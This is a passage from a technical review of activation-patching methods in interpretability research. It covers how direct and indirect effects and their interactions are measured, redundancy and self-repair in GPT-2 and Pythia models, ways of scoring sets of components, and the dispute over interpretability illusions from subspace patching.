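Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the published 26-head circuit. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. All nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by PIE. Overall, the top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the circuit's members, the top 26 by PIE include 14, and the two lists together include 23. The remaining three have negative effects on both measures, and ranking by absolute NIE would put all three in the top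 15.

These counts don't measure accuracy, because the published circuit is not an independent ground truth. Wang and colleagues picked the eight backup heads with a threshold they called arbitrary, and measured them after disabling the name movers, a condition that neither ranking reproduces. The PIE also varies widely across prompt pairs, and for 22 of the 26 heads its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are precise, but they are poor predictors of the effect on any single prompt.

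The sign of a head's INT is not enough to identify its role either. The context-dependent heads help and the negative name movers harm, but both have positive INTs. A negative INT shows that something about the clean run reduces a head's effect, but doesn't identify the component responsible. In fact, three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working.

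### Why earlier tests found so little interaction

Vig and colleagues looked for interaction in their study of gender bias and found almost none. In the longer version of their paper, they show that the total effect equals the sum of their direct and indirect effects (here the PDE and PIE) if the NIE and PIE are equal. They then compared the NIE and PIE for every attention head on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the treatment replaced "she" with "he". The best-fit line for predicting the NIE from the PIE had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two effects therefore agreed on average, but the line left about a fifth of the variation in the NIE unexplained. They left one extreme outlier off the plot, with a PIE of 0.60 and an NIE of 1.07.

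A test with these prompts was unlikely to reveal much interaction, because the treatment only swaps one pronoun for another and so the bypass changes little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction also largely disappears on the name task when the corrupted prompt swaps a token for a comparable one. The rankings by NIE and PIE then nearly match, but prompts that remove the interaction can also remove the evidence that a head matters. With these prompts, the NIE ranking leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

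The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Vig and colleagues expressed each effect as a proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities. Suppose that a head and its bypass each add a fixed amount to the difference between two logits. Their effects then add on the logit scale but multiply on the ratio scale. If the head raises the ratio by 5% and the bypass raises it by 20%, the two together raise it by 26%, and the interaction is one percentage point. If each multiplies the ratio by ten, the proportional effect is 9 for each alone and 99 for both together, and the interaction is 81. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was only 0.25 on the pronoun sentences, so even a purely multiplicative combination would have looked nearly additive.

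The same paper's results for neurons are very different. On sentences about professions, patching all of GPT-2 small's neurons at once had an effect of 112.3, but the separate effects of the individual neurons added up to 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons "combine synergistically". Part of this synergy may arise because the outcome is a ratio. Ten neurons that each multiply the ratio by 1.6 have separate effects that add up to 6 and a joint effect of about 109, even if they are additive in logits. An INT should therefore be interpreted together with the scale of the outcome.

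Interaction is also easy to miss in compiled models. Researchers use these models as benchmarks because, unlike with a trained language model, they know the right answer in advance. Tracr, for example, translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can score a method for finding important components against the program. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits.

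Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested models of this kind and found no difference between the NIE and PIE in most of them. This can happen when the program is a simple chain in which one head finds a token, one MLP transforms it, and the output depends on nothing else. Restoring the head in the corrupted run restores the whole answer, and corrupting it in the clean run destroys the whole answer, so the PIE and NIE both equal the total effect and the INT is zero. Any component outside the chain has a PIE and NIE of zero. Interaction appears only if the program combines two values that both change between the prompts, or computes the same value twice, which a person writing a short program has little reason to do.

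A discovery method can therefore do well on such a benchmark whether it uses noising or denoising, and still miss half a circuit in GPT-2. A fairer benchmark would deliberately include interaction. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer with AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs contribute additively. They used it to check their analysis of three families of discovery methods. Methods that noise one connection at a time or learn which connections to keep find only part of an OR gate. Those that estimate the effects of noising from gradients, which is faster, find none of it. Chen and colleagues note that most existing methods rely on noising.

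### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Ranking components by their PIE alone, with the INT discarded as contamination, can miss components that the task depends on. The PIE is the effect along the paths through the head while the bypass stays fixed at its corrupted value, in a run where the model is not performing the task. A researcher who ranks the name circuit's heads this way leaves out nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name, which the name movers depend on to avoid that name.

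Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on which prompt is labelled clean. Exchanging the clean and corrupted prompts swaps the NIE and PIE and reverses their signs, but leaves the INT unchanged. So neither the NIE nor the PIE is a better measure of the component's real contribution.

One compromise is to divide the interaction equally, giving the component the average of its NIE and PIE. This average equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, when the component and its bypass are the two contributors. M then scores ½ in both the max(M, B) and M × B examples, so the average doesn't show whether a component has a substitute or needs a partner, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

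Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the interaction often describes something real. One of their examples is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In their simplified version, the inflammation heals when the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. The effect through the inflammation is then entirely interaction. High exposure to radiation, by contrast, causes lasting damage to the gonads, which can make a person infertile long after the exposure ended. This is a pure indirect effect. Removing the cause therefore still helps a patient with inflammation but comes too late for one with radiation damage.

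Ikram and VanderWeele's third example is closer to an AND gate. Clownfish are all born male, and a group of males produces a female when one adult changes sex. Offspring then require both the males and the female. If we removed the interaction from the analysis, we would conclude that the female contributes nothing to reproduction. These examples are hypothetical illustrations, so they show only that a mediated interaction can have a clear meaning.

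Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of networks. They recommend keeping the INT as a diagnostic, since a large value is a sign that a conclusion about a component depends on the prompts. They add that a truly modular description of a component would have to control for its interactions with all the others, and that the only methods guaranteed to do this search through combinations of components, which is not feasible for current models. Their interpretation of the INT relied on a circuit whose heads fall into distinct groups that other researchers had already labelled. They expect the values to be much harder to interpret where functions are spread across many components.

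Chen and colleagues use the comparison to classify connections between components. They search for important connections twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They classify connections found only by noising as inputs to AND gates, those found only by denoising as inputs to OR gates, and those found by both as additive. They tested this classification on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two connections into the same component. For the AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For the OR gates, removing one did very little damage, and for the additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions, while the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function.

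The categories depend on the cut-off the researcher chooses. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some additive ones will look like AND gates, so Chen and colleagues keep the two sets about equal in size. Even then, a connection just above the cut-off in one search and just below it in the other gets a label that suggests a qualitative difference. The negative name movers would also look like inputs to AND gates if the researcher went only by the sign of the INT. The NIE and PIE contain more information than the labels, and a researcher who has already noised a component needs one more pass per pair of prompts to denoise it as well.

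## Redundancy, self-repair and sets of components

The paths that bypass a component run largely through other components, and researchers usually want to study several components at once. They score heads one at a time, keep those with the highest scores, and call the set a circuit. This works if the effect of a set is roughly the sum of its members' effects. But components that can replace one another have a larger joint effect than the sum of their individual effects, and components that work in series have a smaller one.

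### Causes that each suffice

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient to produce it alone. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so considering what would have happened without each throw identifies neither as a cause.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that patching single components fails in the same way. Suppose two neurons can each push a third unit close to the top of its range on their own. When both are active, patching either one barely changes the output, so a researcher who keeps only components with effects above some threshold will discard both.

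In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller classes the backup name movers as preemption and says that ablating (disabling) single components finds the first cause but not the backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. If it made up for all of it, ablation would miss the first cause too, just as the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws.

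Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each contribution can be measured. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a result that fits this description, in models that see an image which conflicts with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single-head ablation changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. But ablating one head still moved the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads were jointly pushing the answer past a threshold, not duplicating one another. Counting only changed answers would therefore miss individual contributions that are measurable in the logits.

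### Dependence along a chain

Mueller's other argument is about chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's ducking depends on the boulder, and the hiker's survival depends on ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

A network can have the same structure. Let A be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, with

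B = A

Y = B − A

Patching A changes B by 1, and patching B changes Y by 1, but patching A leaves Y at 0. The natural indirect effect of A is therefore zero, even though B gets its value from A.

Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which, if B depends on A and the output depends on B, the output must also depend on A. It is sufficient that A can bring about every value of B and that B lies on every path from A to the output. Almost no head or neuron meets the second condition, because the residual stream provides paths around it. The entire stream after a layer would meet it, but is too coarse a unit to explain much.

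Requiring every component to affect the final output can therefore leave gaps in a circuit. Earlier researchers had found that the circuit Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the outcome, and found a chain of features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The search also found features that respond to numbers in citations, which reflect the choice of prompts more than how the model counts. Including local causes makes the explanation more complete, but longer and harder to read.

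### Self-repair in language models

The best-documented form of redundancy is self-repair, in which later components offset the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues had seen it in the name circuit, and McGrath and colleagues looked for it on a larger scale in 2023. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport a named athlete plays. One at a time, they replaced the output of each attention layer and each MLP with its output on other prompts.

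One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is replaced and later layers are free to respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they rely on.

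After the ablation, some later attention layers contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally push down the top answer, did so less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored the roughly 70% mentioned earlier. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. The model had been trained without dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the source of backups.

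Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested a less drastic intervention than replacing a whole layer. They ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models. It was incomplete on average but varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

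Perhaps 30% of this repair came from the final rescaling of the residual stream. Removing a head whose output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. In that case, no other component has taken over the head's function.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured these mechanisms separately by ablating the heads that retrieve the right name in the name task. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top ten triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from a net increase in other components' contributions, 0.32 from heads that normally suppress the predicted name but did so less after the ablation, and 0.14 from rescaling.

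They also compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing retrieval heads with a combined direct effect of about 0.8 logits. In two further runs, they stopped selected heads from responding by holding them at their clean values.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Fall in output | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
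| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

The smallest model made up for the entire loss and slightly more, while the largest made up for about a third. But the 12-billion-parameter model lost another 0.30 logits when its backup heads were held fixed, so its backups had not disappeared. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the responses of many heads may partly cancel in the larger models. The study covers one task with templated prompts, and today's leading models are much larger, so it is unknown whether the decline continues.

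Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the compensation called self-repair is already at work before any ablation, although the term suggests a reaction to damage. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually, rather than testing a single altered value as an ablation would, and measured how downstream units responded.

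The downstream units' contributions changed roughly linearly as the signal weakened, whereas a backup that switched on when the signal was lost would contribute a flat amount and then jump. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, which oppose the signal in the normal run and oppose it less as it weakens. Lines fitted to contributions at three signal strengths predicted those at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues had selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different among other units.

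Removing a head can have a small effect even when no other component can replace it, because a counterweight may have been cancelling most of its contribution. If the head adds 1 to the output and the counterweight subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.3. Someone trying to disable a behaviour would have to find and remove a spare copy of the head, but could ignore a counterweight.

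### Adding up the effects of a set

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the joint effect of a set. Let Y(C) be the outcome when every component in the set C has its corrupted value in the clean run, and let Y(∅) be the outcome with nothing patched. Then

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum covers the single components M in C, and the second covers every subset T with at least two members. The cross-interaction, xINT, is what a group contributes beyond the effects of its members and smaller subgroups:

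xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

where R runs over all subsets of T, including the empty one, and |T| is the number of components in T. For two components, A and B, this becomes

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

Y(S) is the model's output when the components in S are patched. The natural indirect effects of A and B are NIE(A) = Y(∅) − Y(A) and NIE(B) = Y(∅) − Y(B), and their joint effect is Y(∅) − Y(A, B). The joint effect is the sum of the two NIEs and a cross-interaction, Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(∅) − Y(A, B). This cross-interaction is also the change in A's NIE once B has been patched, and the change in B's NIE once A has been patched.

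In the following examples, A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Network | NIE(A) | NIE(B) | Joint effect | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Y = max(A, B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Y = A × B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chain: B = A, Y = B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Redundancy makes the cross-interaction positive but the single-head INT negative. Scores can fail to sum to the joint effect even without curvature. The chain is entirely linear, but its scores sum to twice the joint effect because patching either link breaks the same path.

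Both positive and negative cross-interactions occur in GPT-2 small. In the name circuit, all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with an earlier head it relies on have negative cross-interactions, as they would in a chain. The most negative value is −0.503.

The cross-interaction is positive in a task where the model must complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the score for correct endings by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so the cross-interaction, the excess over the sum of the separate effects, is 0.216. The two MLPs partly duplicate each other, so their individual scores understate how much the model depends on the pair.

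### Knocking out a circuit

The same formula applies to two groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the published name circuit, the 118 other heads, and all 144 together, on 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Heads patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Patching all the heads did less damage than patching the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The separate effects add up to 6.19, and adding the cross-interaction of −2.52 gives the joint effect, apart from rounding.

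The figure of 3.68 for patching all 144 heads is the total effect. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, and both prompts in a pair end with the same word, so patching every head makes the last position compute what it would on the corrupted prompt. Patching only the circuit creates a mixture that neither prompt would produce, in which the other 118 heads still process the clean sentence. Those heads help when the circuit is intact, since patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is already patched, they push the model towards the wrong name, and patching them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

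The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness. Researchers patch everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour survives. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the score as the fall in the outcome, so zero is perfect. The name circuit scores 1.44. By their formula, the score combines the individual effects of the 118 heads outside the circuit with the interactions among every subset of them. A score near zero could therefore mean that these heads do nothing, or that large helpful and harmful effects cancel out.

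Faithfulness also tests heads outside the circuit only while the circuit is working. In the max(A, B) network, a circuit containing only A or only B has a perfect score, but neither score reveals the other component. A ranking by NIE would select neither A nor B.

### Searching for sets

A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, and the formula needs the outcome for each one. For the 26 heads of the name circuit, that is about 67 million runs per pair of prompts. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it is about 2 × 10⁴³, so researchers have to choose which combinations to try.

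Wang and colleagues chose their sets by hypothesis, as when they disabled all three name movers to find the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this search for backups into a general procedure. A researcher supplies a set S of known components, ablates each remaining component once with S present and once with S removed, and ranks these components by how much their effect grows without S. For three name movers and 141 other heads, this takes 284 evaluations.

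In their tests, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. The procedure ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Its success rate fell to about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, where compensation depends on what a block computes and not on the size of the disturbance.

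The 94% is not fully independent evidence, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups with a similar test. The method also needs a good initial set, which is hard to find if the first cause is hidden. The change in a component's effect is the sum of its interactions with S at every order, so a component that replaces one member of S and depends on another could show no change.

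Another option is to test all pairs, which takes 10,296 joint runs for 144 heads. This finds a pair of duplicates but can miss a trio. If Y = max(A, B, C), removing any one or two of the components changes nothing, so every single effect and pairwise term is zero and the whole effect is in the three-way term. The choice of partner can also matter a lot. In the name circuit, head 11.2 has a cross-interaction of 0.008 with name mover 9.9 alone, but 0.596 with the three name movers together. The head works against the right answer in the intact model, with an NIE of −0.36, but helps by 0.24 once all three name movers are patched.

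Shapley values instead reduce all the combinations to one score per component. When components are patched one after another, a component's Shapley value is the fall in the outcome when it is patched, averaged over all possible orders. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies this method to a network's units and lists its attractive properties. For instance, the scores add up to the effect of the whole set, and components that contribute equally to every combination get equal scores.

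In terms of the earlier formula, the Shapley value of component M is

NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T) / |T|

where the sum covers every group T of two or more that includes M. Each interaction is thus divided equally among the members of the group. The two MLPs in the year task receive 0.482 and 0.625, which add up to 1.107.

Equal division can hide large effects that depend on which other components are present. If the name circuit and the other 118 heads are treated as two players, the other heads add 1.44 when the circuit is present and subtract 1.08 when it is absent. They receive the average of these effects, 0.18 of the total 1.44, and the circuit receives the remaining 1.26. Equal division can also hide components that duplicate one another. If ten components can each do the same job, each receives a tenth of the credit, and all ten may fall below a threshold that a single component would have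 passed.

Computing exact Shapley values also requires measuring every subset of components, so the method is practical only for a few components or with randomly sampled orders. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it within one attention head to divide the head's importance among its three input channels, which requires only eight combinations. With 144 heads, most orders would measure a head's effect after dozens of others had been patched, in a model that may no longer behave much like the original.

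Assumptions about how components combine can shorten the search, but they tend to fail when components are redundant or interact. *MinShap* (2026), for example, assumes that if restoring a component along with a given set adds no effect, restoring it along with a larger set won't either. The A × B network violates this, since restoring A does nothing until B is also restored. The paper lists strong redundancy, nonlinear interaction and reconfiguration under ablation as cases where the assumption may fail.

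### Redundancy as a property of the model

One reply to these difficulties is that the measurement is correct. If either of two heads can produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, so its NIE is zero, and more prompts or more careful patching would not alter that. Ahmad and colleagues' findings support this reply, because the counterweights they found operate in the undamaged model.

The reply is right about the number, but it doesn't justify leaving both heads out of an explanation. Mueller considers the argument that a simpler search justifies missing a few components, but networks may encode some kinds of function more redundantly than others, so the missing components would be a biased sample. Mueller also answers the objection that overdetermination is a puzzle about all-or-nothing causes, whereas networks have effects of every size. Researchers still make all-or-nothing judgements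 about those effects whenever they use a threshold to decide what belongs in a circuit.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the layers that compensate when that layer is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies this kind of overdetermination as the main reason that causal methods can support several incompatible explanations, and recommends richer interventions. For two heads, four runs are enough to establish that either one suffices, but this claim is about the pair and cannot be split into a score for each head. For larger sets, researchers can make such claims only about the combinations they have tested.

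The number to report then depends on the question. Gupta and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The drop in output is the relevant figure for whether the compressed model still gives good answers, and the drop in direct contribution for whether those ten heads still perform their function.

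## When the patched unit is not the variable in the claim

Researchers use the indirect effects of single components or sets of components to support claims about how a model works on ordinary prompts, which concept a direction represents, or where the model stores a fact. Even an exactly measured effect can't support such a claim if the patched vector is not the variable the claim is about.

### Values and combinations that no prompt produces

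Consistency requires that setting a component to the value it would have taken naturally leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A patched network satisfies this condition. But the condition does not apply to values that never arise naturally, and researchers often insert such values when they replace a component's output with zero or with its mean.

Suppose a head outputs 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and the outcome is the square of that output. The outcome is 1 on every prompt, and swapping the head's value between prompts never changes it. A researcher who replaces the output with its mean, 0, sees the outcome fall from 1 to 0 and may conclude that the model uses the head to tell singular from plural. But no prompt makes the head output 0, so the manipulation itself caused the fall.

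Patching from a second prompt gives the head a value that the model does produce, but that value may never occur alongside what the bypass carries in the clean run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily such combinations arise. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. They prove that patching coordinates is guaranteed to stay within the natural set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

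An exact patch produces a number whether or not the positivity condition holds for a head and its bypass. If the condition fails, though, the number describes a state the model can't naturally enter. The condition will rarely hold in a transformer, because the head and the bypass compute from the same words.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move activations from natural ones in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of activations, a second method replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction to patch. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that one set of vectors must travel to match another. With all three methods, the altered vectors were further from natural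 ones than a comparison set of natural vectors was. Grant and colleagues caution that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

Divergence in directions that later layers do not use is harmless to many claims. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a small network outputs "A" if any of three units is active, and one of them is active only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds x₃ + x₄.

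| Class | Natural activations | x₁ + x₂ | x₃ + x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

This unit is therefore never active on natural inputs, and the network recognises class A through the other two units. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose sums are 1 and 0.5, so the inactive unit becomes active and the network outputs "A". Adding it to the other class B activation also produces "A", but through a unit that real class A inputs use. Judged by success rate, both cases would count as evidence for the same mechanism.

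The hidden route matters for explaining how the network recognises class A, but not for merely showing that the added vector makes the network answer "A".

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched vector towards the average of natural vectors with the values the patch is meant to create. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with almost no change in accuracy. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. Across 30 training runs on artificial data, greater divergence was associated with lower accuracy on new classes (R² = 0.73), but those runs mixed three training methods, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between the methods. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller distance does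 not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

### Distance as a warning sign

Some researchers now check how far a patch moves an activation. *reward-lens* flags a patched value if its Mahalanobis distance from natural values, which is scaled by their spread, is above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two answers. Neither threshold is well founded. For a vector of 64 numbers, a typical natural value already has a Mahalanobis distance of about 8, the square root of 64, so without rescaling the check would flag nearly everything. A correct patch of an important component also has a large effect, so effect size can't distinguish it from a spurious patch.

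*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses distance more carefully. It compares interventions at a token position that strongly affects a model's reported confidence with the same interventions at the next position, where the effect is markedly different. Both sets moved the activations about equally far, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the difference. This control does not rule out a hidden pathway, because two shifts of the same length can point in different directions.

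Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance measures by planting extra pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to a 7-billion-parameter model. The pathways were silent on every test prompt. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5.

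On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across all models, tasks and kinds of pathway.

A test that looked at the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range from natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

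In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. This is some reassurance about ordinary patching, but only for hidden pathways that push neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to planted pathways that kept every neuron in range, it detected at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on those pathways.

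### A direction made of two unrelated parts

A concept usually occupies only part of a component, so researchers often patch a single direction within it. This replaces the activation's projection on that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the desired output when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching such a direction can produce that output even if the model does not use the direction on normal prompts.

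Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

Y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Let x be 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, so the total effect is 2. The component consists of h₁ and h₂, and h₃ is the bypass. The unit h₁ tracks the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The unit h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant. We patch along the direction halfway between them, v = (0.707, 0.707).

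1. The clean activation (1, 0) has a projection of 0.707 on v, and the corrupted activation (−1, 0) has a projection of −0.707.
2. The patch moves the clean activation along v by the difference, −1.414, which gives (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).
3. The output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, exactly what the corrupted prompt produces.

| Part patched into the clean run | Component afterwards | Output | Indirect effect |
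|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| The whole component | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Direction (0.707, 0.707) | (0, −1) | −1 | 2 |
| Direction (0.707, −0.707) | (0, 1) | 3 | −2 |

The direction seems to account for the prompt's entire effect, although patching the whole component has no effect. The component differs between the prompts only in h₁ and affects the output only through h₂, and nothing but the patch connects the two.

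Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task, with the order of the two names as the concept. They used DAS to learn a direction in the neuron activations of an MLP that lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. They removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions. For comparison, they learned a direction in the residual stream and removed the part that does not affect where the name movers attend.

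| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, while almost none of the effect in the residual stream did. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion, and recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking the direction in other ways.

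### The reply and the state of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well include some of those dimensions. In the small network above, even h₃, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct direction, has a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

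The result depends on how the remaining vector is scaled. Wu and colleagues use it at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test patches the whole line on which the vector lies, which amounts to stretching it back to length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this and expect it to strengthen their objection, but in this network it restores the full effect for both directions, including the supposedly illusory one. The output depends on only one combination of the three units, so removing the disconnected part makes the two directions identical. The small network therefore can't show whether the test is sound, and evidence for an illusion has to come from larger models.

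Wu and colleagues also dispute that evidence. The patch flipped only 4.2% of predictions in a model that is right more than 90% of the time, and they take this as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. For example, if a model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of this size matters because several components usually share a task, and three such shifts would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only have produced a direction that returns the other prompt's answer. The objection is fair for that experiment, but the directions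 in the name task did work on new names and sentence templates.

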